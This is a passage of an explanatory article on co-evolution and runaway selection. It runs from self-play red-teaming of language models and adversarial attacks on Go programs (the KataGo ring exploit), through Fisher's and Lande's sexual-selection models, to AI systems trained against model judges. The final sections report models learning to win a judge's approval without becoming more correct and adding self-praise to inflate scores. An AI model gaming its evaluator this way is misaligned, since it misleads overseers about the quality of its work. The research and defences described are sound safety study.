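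This problem comes from the rewards and would remain if the attacker and defender were separate models. Sharing weights causes a different problem, because any change that improves the defence also alters the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles drift into agreement, so the attacks stop putting pressure on the defender. They kept the base model frozen and trained a small separate set of weights for each role. Against Self-RedTeam's defenders, the resulting attackers had a success rate about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's own attackers.

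A cruder form of sharing, in which the same output is scored once as each player in a zero-sum game, stops learning altogether. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers this case under a training method that compares each output's reward with the average of a group. The output earns *r* in one role and −*r* in the other, so the group's average is zero. Training then raises and lowers the output's probability by equal amounts, and the model learns nothing about the game. This doesn't happen in Self-RedTeam, where the attack and the reply are different pieces of text.

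### How to tell progress from change

A rising score against current opponents doesn't prove progress, because the opponents may have got worse. Researchers therefore distinguish between *local progress* against current opponents, *historical progress* against earlier ones, and *global progress* against all possible ones.

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a test of historical progress. After a run, the experimenter takes the best individual from each generation and plays it against the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one. The results are shown as a grid of shaded squares called a CIAO plot, for "current individual against ancestral opponents". Steady progress should give smooth shading, with the easiest wins against the oldest opponents. Regular cycling should give diagonal bands, because an agent beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older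 ones and beats those from a full cycle ago.

In practice the plots are hard to read. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published examples. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that irregular cycles and random drift can both produce the tartan pattern, which some researchers had taken as a sign of cycling. They recommend adding tests specific to the problem, such as recording which strategies the best players use over time.

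A *master tournament* extends the grid to future opponents. If predators from generation 600 do better than those from generation 500 against prey from generation 1,000, they have improved against opponents that neither group has met. But the future prey come from the same run and may have inherited its peculiarities. A *cross-test* avoids this problem by matching the best agents from one run against the best opponents from a separate run.

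Nolfi and Pagliuca used all these ideas to compare four algorithms. A predator robot tried to touch a prey robot as quickly as possible in a walled arena three metres square. The sooner it succeeded, the closer its score was to 1, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's. Each algorithm had ten runs of 75 billion simulated steps.

The basic Archive algorithm stored the best robot from every generation and tested new robots against ten randomly chosen from that store. Maxsolve* limited the store to 25,000 robots and removed those that did no better than another stored robot against opponents from any period. Archive* had ten separate populations add to one shared store, which made the opponents more varied.

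The Generalist algorithm kept 80 predators and 80 prey, with no archive. It trained copies of ten agents from one side against ten opponents from the other. Every 20 generations it tested these copies against all 80 opponents, and a copy replaced one of the weakest members only if it did better than that member overall. This usually eliminated changes that helped against the ten training opponents but hurt against the rest.

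Nolfi and Pagliuca then picked the best predator and prey from each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey. The average scores were:

| | Predators | Prey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist robots were significantly better than all the others, and Archive* was significantly better than Archive. The difference between Maxsolve* and Archive could have been due to chance. All four algorithms made long-term progress in the master tournaments, but only the Generalist improved in every phase, while the others sometimes got worse.

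Results still varied widely between pairings, with standard deviations around 0.4 for every algorithm. One Generalist predator that was effective against most prey spun harmlessly on the spot whenever a particular prey moved back and forth. The experiment covers only one task, and Nolfi had helped develop the winning method.

### Archives and outside opponents

An archive of past opponents makes it harder for a population to forget how to beat them, because strategies lose points when they lose to an old opponent. Digital Red Queen reports far fewer cycles with a full archive. But Simione and Nolfi point out that archives promote historical progress, meaning improvement against past opponents, without guaranteeing global progress, meaning improvement against opponents in general. They cite a 1998 experiment in which robots evolved against a full archive got steadily better against the stored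 opponents, yet were less effective than robots evolved without one. The stored opponents may be too alike, and the robots can learn their quirks instead of general skills.

Randomly generated opponents avoid that problem, but they don't get stronger, so agents trained on them never learn to beat strong ones. Shi and colleagues tried a compromise that scores each agent partly against a fixed reference opponent and partly against the current population. Their method replaces the reference only when a new one has passed predefined tests.

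Funes and colleagues broke up the collusion in Tron by bringing in people, who had no part in the spiralling routine and kept trying to win. They put the game on the internet, kept 100 computer players, and regularly replaced the ten that did worst against human visitors. Over two months and 22,494 games, the computer's share of wins rose from roughly 28% to 35%. That understates the improvement because the visitors were learning too. The computer won 67% of people's first games but only 44% of their tenth. Counting only the first ten games of people who played at least ten, its share rose from about 40% to nearly 64%, though the individual results were very noisy.

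### Leagues and mixtures of past policies

Developers can train some agents specifically to find weaknesses in others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The main agents in its *league* trained against themselves and a growing collection of frozen past players. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to beat the current main agents or to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players, and the system periodically reset some of them so that they would look for new weaknesses. AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. However, a league protects only against the weaknesses its exploiters find, and training it takes a great deal of computation.

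*Policy-space response oracles*, a method from Lanctot and colleagues (2017), chooses training opponents more systematically. It keeps a set of policies (complete ways of playing) and records how well each does against the others. It then computes an equilibrium mixture of the stored policies, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, and adds the new policy to the set.

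In rock-paper-scissors, the method might start with Rock alone. The best response is Paper. Between Rock and Paper, the equilibrium is to play Paper every time, so the next policy is Scissors. With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so the process stops. Training against only the latest policy would have led from Scissors back to Rock. Like averaging in the gradient game, the mixture works because the past policies can be balanced as a group even if each one is easy to beat.

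Testing takes more computation as the set grows, since 100 policies make 4,950 pairs. Larger games may need many policies before the mixture is hard to exploit, and training each new one is a difficult learning problem. In Shi and colleagues' tests, policy-space response oracles came closer to equilibrium than any other method in rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 moves.

They did much worse in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. When both hunt hare, the outcome is mediocre but stable, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The average rate of cooperation over 30 runs was 0.23, and the spread suggests full cooperation in about seven runs and none in the others. Finding any equilibrium is enough in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff,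 but in other games the equilibrium found may be a bad one.

### Go programs and their blind spot

Training an opponent only to beat one fixed agent can expose weaknesses that self-play missed. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained such opponents against simulated robots that had learned contact games through self-play. The attackers won by confusing their victims, without becoming strong players in general. Their success also proved that the victims hadn't reached an equilibrium with their training partners, because no new opponent can lower a player's win rate at an equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

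*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) found the same weakness in two simpler simulated games. Some agents were hard to attack, though, and in one game the attack worked only if the players could send each other signals.

The best-known case involves KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human that had learned mainly by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The most effective attack led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. KataGo didn't seem to detect the threat until it was too late. The attackers played Go poorly, and amateurs could beat them easily. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form an intransitive cycle that includes a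 superhuman player.

The attack also worked, though less reliably, on other leading Go programs it hadn't trained against. Matches among those programs would therefore have been a poor test for this weakness. Cross-tests have the same limit, because separate runs can share a weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first added hand-built examples of the ring position to KataGo's training, the second trained attackers and defenders in alternating rounds, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

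## How can mate choice push a trait to an arbitrary extreme?

An agent can also leave many descendants because others choose it as a mate, and the choosers' preferences can evolve too. In *runaway selection*, a trait and the standard that favours it each drive further change in the other. Biologists developed the idea to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which takes energy to grow, makes flying harder and leaves the bird more exposed to predators.

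### Fisher's argument

The explanation comes from R. A. Fisher. Suppose that some peahens prefer long tails, and that chicks partly inherit both tail length and preference. Peahens with the preference mate more often with long-tailed males, so their chicks tend to get genes for long tails from the father and genes for the preference from the mother. Sons and daughters both carry both kinds of gene, although only sons grow the tails and only daughters choose mates.

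Once genes for long tails and genes for preferring them tend to occur together, anything that helps long-tailed males reproduce also spreads the preference. As the preference grows stronger, long-tailed males get more mates, which spreads long tails faster and strengthens the preference further. A peahen with the preference gains her advantage a generation later, through sons that attract more mates, even if she raises no more chicks than her neighbours.

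Fisher thought that a preference might start out useful, for instance if males with slightly longer tails were healthier. He argued in 1930, in passages reproduced in Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection*, that the speed of change is proportional to the development already reached, so growth is exponential. He also wrote that this growth may be checked when long tails reduce males' survival enough to offset their gain in matings, or when they kill so many males that preferring them brings less advantage.

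An ornament that lowers survival can't spread while few females prefer it. In *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020) simulated a population with one gene for an ornament and another for the preference. One copy of the ornament gene cut a male's survival by 10%, so he needed about 11% more matings to make up for it. While the ornament is rare, males with it get that many only if the preference gene's frequency is above roughly 17%. When the preference started at 25%, the ornament spread and the preference rose with it. When it started at 15%, both declined.

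Veller and colleagues compare the preference gene to a *greenbeard gene*, a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. A female who picks an ornamented male is more likely than chance to pick a carrier of her own preference gene. The preference stops spreading once every male has the ornament, because females then have nothing to choose between. In the simulations, mutation kept some plain males in the population, so the preference could keep spreading.

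### Lande's model

Lande (1981) put Fisher's argument into equations for traits that depend on many genes, such as tail length. In the model, males provide only genes, and every female mates and has the same number of offspring whichever male she picks. Let *z* be the average tail length, *T* the length best for survival, and *y* the average strength of females' preference.

Suppose that a male has tail length *x*. His chance of surviving follows a bell curve around *T* with width *w*, so it is proportional to exp(−(*x* − *T*)²/2*w*²). His appeal to a female with preference *y* is proportional to exp(*yx*). If *y* is 0.15, for example, each extra unit of tail makes her about 16% more likely to choose him. Multiplying survival by appeal, taking the logarithm and finding its slope at the average tail length gives

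*D* = *y* − (*z* − *T*)/*w*²

*D* is the pull of preference minus the pull of survival. Longer-tailed males leave more offspring when it is positive, and shorter-tailed males do when it is negative. If selection is weak, the changes in each generation are

change in *z* = *GD*/2

change in *y* = *BD*/2

Here *G* is the trait's genetic variance, which measures how much males differ because of their genes. *B* is the genetic covariance between trait and preference, which is positive when genes for long tails tend to occur with genes for preferring long tails. The changes are halved because selection acts only on males. Selection does not act directly on the preference in these equations, so the preference changes only through *B*.

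Both averages stop changing when *D* = 0, which means *y* = (*z* − *T*)/*w*². This is a whole line of equilibria instead of a single point, because for any tail length there is some strength of preference that exactly offsets its cost in survival. To see whether a population approaches the line, put the two changes into the formula for *D*:

new *D* = *D* + *BD*/2 − *GD*/(2*w*²) = *D* × [1 + (*B* − *G*/*w*²)/2]

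The gap shrinks if *B*/*G* is less than 1/*w*² and grows if it is greater. The second case is the runaway, in which each increase in tail length strengthens the preference by more than it strengthens natural selection against long tails.

If *G* = 1 and *w*² = 20, then *G*/*w*² is 0.05. With *B* at 0.02, the gap shrinks by 1.5% a generation and halves about every 46 generations. With *B* at 0.10, it grows by 2.5% a generation and doubles about every 28 generations.

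### In what sense the outcome is arbitrary

Suppose *B* is 0.02 and the average tail starts at the survival optimum. If the tail grows by *d* units, the preference rises by 0.02*d*. The population reaches the line when *y* + 0.02*d* = 0.05*d*, where *y* is the starting preference, so the final tail is *y*/0.03 units from the optimum.

| Starting preference | Final tail length, compared with the optimum | Final preference | Average male's survival, compared with a male at the optimum |
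| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.06 | +2 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.15 | +5 | 0.25 | 54% |
| −0.15 | −5 | −0.25 | 54% |

Every row has the same genetic variances, predators and best tail for survival. The tail a population ends with depends on where the population began, so it can't be predicted from the environment alone. Chance can also move a population along the line, since no force pushes it back. Two isolated populations of one species may come to prefer different ornaments, which could eventually stop them from interbreeding.

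With *B* at 0.10 and a starting preference of 0.15, the average tail would be 7 units above the optimum after 50 generations and 32 units above it after 100. A male with that tail would have about four trillionths of the survival chance of a male at the optimum, so no real population would get that far. The model can't show where a runaway stops, because it leaves out the loss of males that Fisher described and assumes that genetic variation never runs out, but it can explain how one starts.

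Whether a runaway occurs also depends on the kind of preference. The females above have an open-ended preference, under which longer is always better. Suppose each female instead has a favourite tail length and tolerates departures from it of about *v* units. The condition for a runaway then becomes *B*/*G* > 1 + *v*²/*w*², which is much harder to meet (Lande and Arnold, 1985, *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*). *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected* (Hall, Kirkpatrick and West, 2000) also found that open-ended preferences are especially prone to runaway, while a runaway with fixed favourites requires very large differences between females.

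Lande and Arnold also asked whether the ornament's effect on females, who often inherit a weaker version of it, could stop the process. If the ornament harms females too, selection on them slows a runaway, but the condition for a runaway stays the same as long as the genes for the ornament don't also directly affect the preference. *Runaway evolution from male-male competition* finds similar lines of equilibria, stable or unstable, when males use the trait to threaten rivals. The mathematics therefore doesn't require mate choice, and it might also apply to artificial agents.

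### What happens when choice is costly

Comparing males takes time and can expose a female to predators. If such costs put a force *C* directly on the preference, the equations become

change in *z* = (*GD* + *BC*)/2

change in *y* = (*BD* + *HC*)/2

where *H* is the preference's genetic variance. Unless trait and preference are perfectly correlated, both changes can be zero only when *D* and *C* are both zero. If having no preference is cheapest, *C* is zero only at *y* = 0, and then *D* is zero only at *z* = *T*. Even a slight cost therefore replaces the line of equilibria with a single point, at which females have no preference and males no ornament.

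The preference that least reduces a female's fitness may not be zero, however. Eyes that evolved to find red fruit might make red males easier to notice, and ignoring them would then take extra effort. The textbook supplement *Evolution of Female Preferences* (CSHL Press) explains that the population then moves to the preference that is best for females' immediate fitness, which is usually not the one best for male survival. The ornament would persist, but its size would depend on the females' senses instead of the population's history.

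Runaways can occur even when being choosy lowers fitness. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, reviewed some 20 models and found that runaways were possible in every scenario, including some with this disadvantage. In others, the ornament and the preference grew and shrank in endless cycles. A preference may also have benefits that offset the disadvantage. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* points out that a conspicuous ornament helps a female find a male of her own species among many similar-looking insects.

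### Good genes and handicaps

Under the *good-genes* account, an ornament shows that a male carries genes for health or vigour, which his daughters inherit as well as his sons. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that the ornament is informative because it is a burden. If a large tail burdens a weak male more than a strong one, only strong males can bear it. Biologists call this the *handicap principle*.

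Many biologists doubted Zahavi's handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen showed mathematically that handicaps can stay honest signals if males adjust them to their own quality. In *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, Fromhage (2022) writes that Zahavi used the term for several different ideas, including the mistaken one that signals evolve through a special kind of selection that favours waste. The principle also doesn't easily explain how a preference starts. In *Sexual Selection*, Pomiankowski (1987) found conditions under which handicaps and preferences for them run away together, but none in which a rare handicap could start the process by itself.

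Good genes and Fisher's process can operate together. If females use males' tails to choose healthy mates, genes for the preference also become associated with genes for the tail, and attractive fathers have attractive sons. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022), in *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality*, simulated both processes together in populations of 1,000 animals over up to a million generations. Having a preference did not itself reduce a female's number of offspring, but comparing more males did.

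When every ornament was arbitrary, females largely stopped searching once the penalty for searching was set above 0.0001. When the ornaments were handicaps, females kept searching at 0.01, a hundred times higher. When both kinds were present, the handicaps made searching worthwhile and the arbitrary ornaments spread too, because a female who is already comparing males can act on all her preferences. Even for handicaps, having attractive sons could matter as much to the evolution of preferences as having healthy offspring.

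The benefit from good genes may be small in nature. In 1999 Anders Møller and Rauno Alatalo combined results from 22 species and found an average correlation of 0.122 between fathers' attractive traits and their offspring's survival, as reported in *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"*. That correlation accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in survival.

Researchers still dispute whether such a small benefit can outweigh the costs of choice. Mark Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton estimated in 1997 that good genes could shift the average preference by at most 3.5% of a standard deviation per generation, and argued that direct selection could be more than ten times as strong. Fry recalculated the evolutionary rates behind that comparison in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference* (2022). The highest average was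 1.5%, for mammals that had recently colonised new places. Fry concludes that theory alone can't settle which kind of selection is stronger. Fry also disputes Mead and Arnold's suggestion that good genes must have a weak effect because the path from preference to ornament to fitness is long, arguing that any causal path can be divided into more steps.

### Is the covariance there?

Fisher's process requires *B* to be positive. Choice should make it so, but probably not by much. Fry gives an approximation for the genetic correlation *r*, which is *B* rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

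*r* ≈ ½ × *m* × *h*(preference) × *h*(trait)

Here *m* is the correlation between females' preferences and their mates' traits, and each *h* is the square root of a *heritability*, the share of the variation that comes from genes. If *m* is 0.5 and the heritabilities are 0.25 and 0.36, then *r* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.075. To have an 80% chance of detecting even an ordinary correlation of that size, researchers need about 1,400 pairs of measurements. Genetic correlations are harder to detect because researchers have to estimate them from relatives.

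As expected, the evidence is mixed. Greenfield, Alem and colleagues (2014), in *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*, found significant positive correlations in fewer than 20% of the species they surveyed, and an overall correlation only slightly above zero. Sharma, Wilson and Hosken (2016), in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection*, argue that the negative results almost certainly reflect experiments that were too small. Another review counted studies instead of species and found evidence of a covariance in 63% of the 43 it included.

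A correlation of 0.075 would make a runaway difficult in the worked example, where *B* has to exceed 0.05. Since *B* = *r*√(*GH*), the genetic standard deviation of the preference would have to be at least 0.67. For a runaway, an extra unit of tail that made a male 16% more appealing to the average female would have to more than double his appeal to a female whose preference was one standard deviation stronger. Mead and Arnold likewise think that stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, because they require less extreme genetic values.

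Breeding experiments show that preferences and traits can change together. In *Evolution of divergent female mating preference in response to experimental sexual selection*, fruit flies evolved either in pairs or with several males competing for each female. The males' songs came to differ, and females became more likely to mate when they heard songs like those of their own line's males. This fits Fisher's account, but the females' preference could have changed for other reasons, such as selection to avoid harmful matings.

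Mate choice can fail to change the trait it favours. In *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, Roff (2025) let each female cricket visit two calling males. For 11 generations, females in some lines mated with the male they preferred, while females in other lines mated at random. Preferred males spent more time calling, but calling time didn't increase. Roff's simulation suggests this was because selection on genetically linked parts of the song counteracted direct selection on calling time. Over eight generations, direct selection would have raised calling time by 0.18 standard deviations, but the linked selection would have lowered it by 0.11.

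Preference weakened in the random-mating lines, as Fisher's account predicts. But the genetic correlations between preference and song didn't clearly fall. If they came only from mate choice and the genes lay far apart, random mating should halve them each generation. Roff suspects that some genes affect both song and preference. The estimates were too imprecise to be sure, and only two of the 14 correlations differed significantly from zero.

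### Fisher's process as the null model

The ornithologist Richard Prum has argued that biologists should treat Fisher's runaway process as the *null model*, the explanation they assume until evidence rules it out. Anyone who says a tail signals good health would then have to show that it does. National Geographic reports that Prum also considers runaway more powerful and flexible than selection for honest signals. The magazine quotes a critic who called it "methodologically wicked" to accept runaway without strong proof. Other critics think such burdensome displays must bring some major benefit.

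Lande's model answers that last objection, because a trait that greatly reduces survival can still spread if enough females prefer it. Prum's proposal also helps researchers avoid assuming that every ornament must be useful. But failing to find good genes in a species wouldn't show that Fisher's process produced its ornaments, since the study might have been too small to detect them. The simplest version of the null model also assumes that being choosy doesn't reduce a female's own survival or reproduction, and researchers have rarely measured whether it does.

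### Is it a mistake to follow the fashion?

Under runaway selection, it seems rational for each female to pick a mate with a fashionable tail, because her sons will need to be attractive. Yet everyone would apparently do better if no one cared about tails.

Lande's model supports the first half of the puzzle, with a qualification. In the table's population whose tails ended up 5 units above the optimum, a male with the best tail for survival is 1.87 times as likely to survive as the average male. But if he survives he gets only 29% as many matings, so he leaves about 54% as many offspring. If tail length were fully inherited, his sons with an average female would have tails halfway between his and the average, and would leave about 86% as many offspring as average males. A female who mates with him therefore has fewer grandchildren than one who mates with an average male. But she wouldn't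 gain by choosing a male with an especially long tail either, because at equilibrium males with average tails leave the most offspring.

This makes the situation more like choosing which side of the road to drive on than like a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the better choice. If all the females lost their preference and tails returned to the survival optimum, no female would gain by reviving the preference alone. But when *B* is large enough for a runaway, that state is unstable, and a small preference arising by chance would restart the process.

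Whether everyone would do better without the fashion depends on whether "better" means survival or number of offspring. More males would survive, but the average number of offspring per male wouldn't change, because every female in the basic model has the same number of offspring and every chick has one father. *Peak shifts and extinction under sex-specific selection* reports that in a related model by Lande, sexual selection redistributes fitness without changing its average. The population loses offspring only if there are other harmful effects, for instance if females use energy searching for mates, inherit a harmful version of the ornament or have too few males left to mate with.

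Females probably can't escape runaway selection by ignoring attractiveness and choosing mates only for their "real" fitness. Attractiveness affects how many grandchildren a female has, and it is hard to separate from other parts of fitness. For example, a nest that a male builds during courtship may attract a female and also shelter her chicks. One possible test is whether a preference would still benefit a female if no other female shared it. A preference for good nests or healthy genes would, but one that helps only by producing attractive sons would not. Many ornaments probably bring both kinds of benefit.

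Competition between groups might also favour plainer tastes, if ornaments reduced a group's total number of offspring. But it would favour groups whose members fought less over food or territory too, so it doesn't explain what is special about runaway selection. A group's ability to keep out newcomers doesn't show that its customs are good for it. If green-bearded animals attacked everyone without a green beard, and blue-bearded animals attacked everyone without a blue one, a few newcomers of either colour would fail in a large population of the other.

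## Can artificial agents undergo runaway selection without mating?

Artificial agents can, in principle, undergo runaway selection without mating. Fisher's process needs mating only because it puts genes for a trait and genes for preferring that trait into the same offspring, and artificial agents can link the two in other ways. A language model that grades its own answers uses the same network to answer and to grade, so training that changes its answers also changes its grading. Experiments up to 2026 show this kind of feedback making models worse over a few rounds of training, but they don't yet show a trait growing towards an arbitrary extreme, as a peacock's tail does.

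### What has to replace mating

Runaway selection without mating requires some agents to choose among others, using standards that they inherit or learn. Growth in the chosen trait must also tend to strengthen the standards that favour it. Any *outside anchor* must be too weak to stop the process. An outside anchor is a force that holds the trait or the standards in place, such as predators or a test with known answers.

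Lande's condition for a runaway still makes sense without the genetics. Suppose each extra unit of a trait adds *k* to the resistance against its further growth and *b* to the strength of the judges' taste for it. The trait runs away if *b* is greater than *k*. In Lande's model, *b* is *B*/*G* and *k* is 1/*w*², but the condition is the same however the taste comes to follow the trait.

A fixed judge has a *b* of zero. If its taste is 0.15 and *k* is 0.05, the trait stops growing at 3 units, where taste and resistance balance. Agents can still exploit a fixed judge's mistakes, sometimes severely, but the judge's taste can't escalate along with their trait.

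Now suppose that the judge does update, and that an anchor removes a share *c* of its taste each round:

change in *z* = *g*(*y* − *kz*)

change in *y* = *b* × (change in *z*) − *cy*

Here *g* measures how quickly the agents respond. With any anchor, however weak, the only resting point is *y* = *z* = 0, as in Lande's model when choosing lowers the chooser's fitness.

But the agents and judge return to that resting point only if *c*(1 − *gk*) is greater than *g*(*b* − *k*). If *g* is 0.5, *b* is 0.10 and *k* is 0.05, the anchor has to remove more than about 2.6% of the judge's taste each round. If the anchor is weaker, the trait runs away, though the trait may swing back and forth as it grows.

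Much of the rest of the biology applies only by analogy. The variances in Lande's model are genetic, and nothing in a neural network obeys the same equations. A peahen that prefers a popular trait benefits when her sons inherit it and attract more mates, whereas a model that judges others usually gains nothing when the ones it prefers do well. Developers can also restore an earlier version of a judge, which is impossible with a species.

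### Social selection and interacting phenotypes

Even in biology, choice and rivalry can exaggerate traits that have nothing to do with mating. Mary Jane West-Eberhard called this process *social selection*, meaning differences in reproductive success that result from social competition, whatever the individuals compete for. Nestlings competing for their parents' attention are under social selection, and so are birds competing for territory. Sexual selection is the special case in which individuals compete for mates. *Sexual selection is a form of social selection* argues that biologists have largely ignored this framework, although it could explain many ornaments and weapons that seem harmful to survival.

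Social life can also exaggerate a trait before selection acts on it. In 1997 Allen Moore, Edmund Brodie and Jason Wolf published a model of *interacting phenotypes*, which are traits that depend partly on the traits of others. Imagine two people in a noisy restaurant, each of whom speaks louder when the other does. If each would speak at level *a* alone and adds a fraction *p* of the other's level, then

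*z*₁ = *a* + *pz*₂

*z*₂ = *a* + *pz*₁

Both end up at *a*/(1 − *p*), which is twice the original level if *p* is 0.5 and ten times if *p* is 0.9. The level rises this much because each person responds to the other's response, adding *p* times the original level, then *p*² times, then *p*³ times and so on.

The effect is larger when everyone changes. If *p* is 0.5 and only one person's starting level rises by 1, that person ends up 1/(1 − *p*²), or 1.33, units louder. If both starting levels rise by 1, both people end up 2 units louder. Selection that raises *a* across a population can therefore change the trait faster than experiments on single animals would suggest.

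This is amplification, and it stops by itself as long as *p* is below 1. At 1 or above, the equations have no stable resting point, and only an outside limit ends the escalation. Amplification can contribute to a runaway if the trait also changes what selection favours. In *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, for example, a signal of aggression changes how rivals behave, which alters selection on the signal.

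Biologists can estimate *p* by measuring how one animal's trait varies with its partner's, as *Detecting Cryptic Indirect Genetic Effects* explains, but they rarely do. Bailey and Desjonquères (2021), in *The Indirect Genetic Effect Interaction Coefficient ψ*, found that studies defined the coefficient inconsistently and that most used a different approach. They also warn that measurement problems may severely distort conclusions about evolution. The model allows a value of 0.9, but we shouldn't assume that value is typical of animals, let alone of AI systems.

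### Wandering preferences in a simulation

Miller and Todd (1993), in *Evolutionary wanderlust*, tested what happens when artificial agents evolve their own preferences. Each of 100 individuals had two traits, which could stand for antenna size and wing colour, and these set its position on a map whose opposite edges joined. Each individual also had genes for the direction and distance of its ideal mate from one of its parents. For instance, it might prefer a mate with larger antennae and greener wings than that parent had.

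For each mating, the program picked one individual as mother and another as father. The mother chose by her directional preference, while the father preferred partners who resembled one of his parents. If both accepted, they had two offspring with a mixture of their genes and a few mutations. Otherwise the mother tried another partner, up to 500 times.

At the start, every individual was near the centre of the map and preferred mates to the north-east. With no other selection, the population moved north-east for at least 50 generations. Around generation 200, the preferences began to turn north and then west, and the population turned with them. The population moved steadily over short periods because traits and preferences reinforced each other, but over longer periods chance changed its direction.

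Miller and Todd then added natural selection that favoured the south-west corner. A population took about 200 generations to settle there when its preferences pointed away from the corner, compared with 50 when they pointed towards it. Neither population stayed there. In the first run, the preferences had scattered by generation 378, and by generation 450 the population had moved well north of the best place for survival.

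Miller and Todd partly built the wandering into their simulation by setting a minimum distance for the preferences, so no mother could evolve to want a partner just like her parent. She could also reject hundreds of partners without having fewer offspring. The reproductive penalties that suppress exaggeration in Fisher's models therefore had little effect.

Miller and Todd hoped that engineers could use this wandering to explore possible designs. Ordinary selection may settle on the nearest good design, while arbitrary mate preferences could carry the population away to find others. Mate preferences can also split a population into species, which might explore several kinds of jet engine at once. But they didn't test this on a design problem. A wandering population will also leave good designs behind, so an engineer would at least need to store the best ones along the way.

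### Exploiting a judge without changing it

Miller and Todd's agents still mated, so their offspring inherited traits and preferences together. Researchers can now study choice without mating by having one language model write answers and the same model or another judge them.

A rising score from a model judge doesn't show that the judge's standard has moved. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems in a format that left it little room to reason. The model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct solutions, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

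The writer and judge were the same model, so training could have changed either one. Zhou therefore tested a frozen copy of the original judge on 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers from after training than from before it. This suggests that much of the rise came from the writer learning to exploit weaknesses the judges already had.

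This kind of exploitation has a limit, since the acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%. Over five rounds it levelled off near 90%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was also much smaller when the model could reason step by step, because it made fewer mistakes that the judge could wrongly accept. Zhou's simple remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to redo the calculation.

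Some exploits resemble ornaments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how software environments will respond, describes how a model can learn to add praise for its own prediction. The praise raises the judge's score without making the prediction more accurate. The system counters this by basing part of the reward on a rule-based check that praise can't influence.

A trait can also spread without the judge favouring it. In one run from *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), none of the first 400 outputs used a certain format, but 391 of the last 400 did. Over the same period, the judge's average reward fell from −1.10 to −1.41. The judge had failed to penalise the format, which the final test rejected. Someone who saw only the outputs might have mistaken this drift for runaway selection.

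### When the judge learns too

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a changing judge from ordinary exploitation. An 8-billion-parameter model answered questions, judged whether its own answers were safe, and trained on those judgements for three rounds. They measured answer quality as the share of answers approved by GPT-5, the outside standard.

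In the first round only, Zhu and colleagues reversed some of the model's correct judgements, which reduced its agreement with GPT-5 to 72.1%. They then continued training two versions from the same point, one with the current model as judge and the other with the original, frozen judge. Over the next two rounds, answer quality fell by 12.8 percentage points with the updating judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one. When the initial agreement was only 17.0%, quality fell by 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively.

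Without the reversed judgements, the model's answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over the three rounds, so an updating judge isn't always harmful. Zhu and colleagues explain both outcomes by the shared network. An update that improves the answers can also improve the judging, but one based on bad judgements can make the judging worse, leaving a less reliable judge for the next round. They prove this for a single update and leave the full sequence of rounds to future work.

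Zhu and colleagues also tested the link between answering and judging more directly. A smaller model collapsed even without reversed judgements, with answer quality falling from 88.6% to 45.4%. They then trained it again, but halved the part of each update that would have changed its verdicts on 16 sample answers. This time its answer quality ended at 84.4%, which is good evidence that the link caused much of the decline. Halving that part of the update amounts to reducing *b* in the model above.

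However, Zhu and colleagues measured a collapse in quality as mistakes accumulated, rather than a growing preference for a particular trait, and they ran only three rounds. Their experiment shows that the feedback exists, but not how far it would push a trait.

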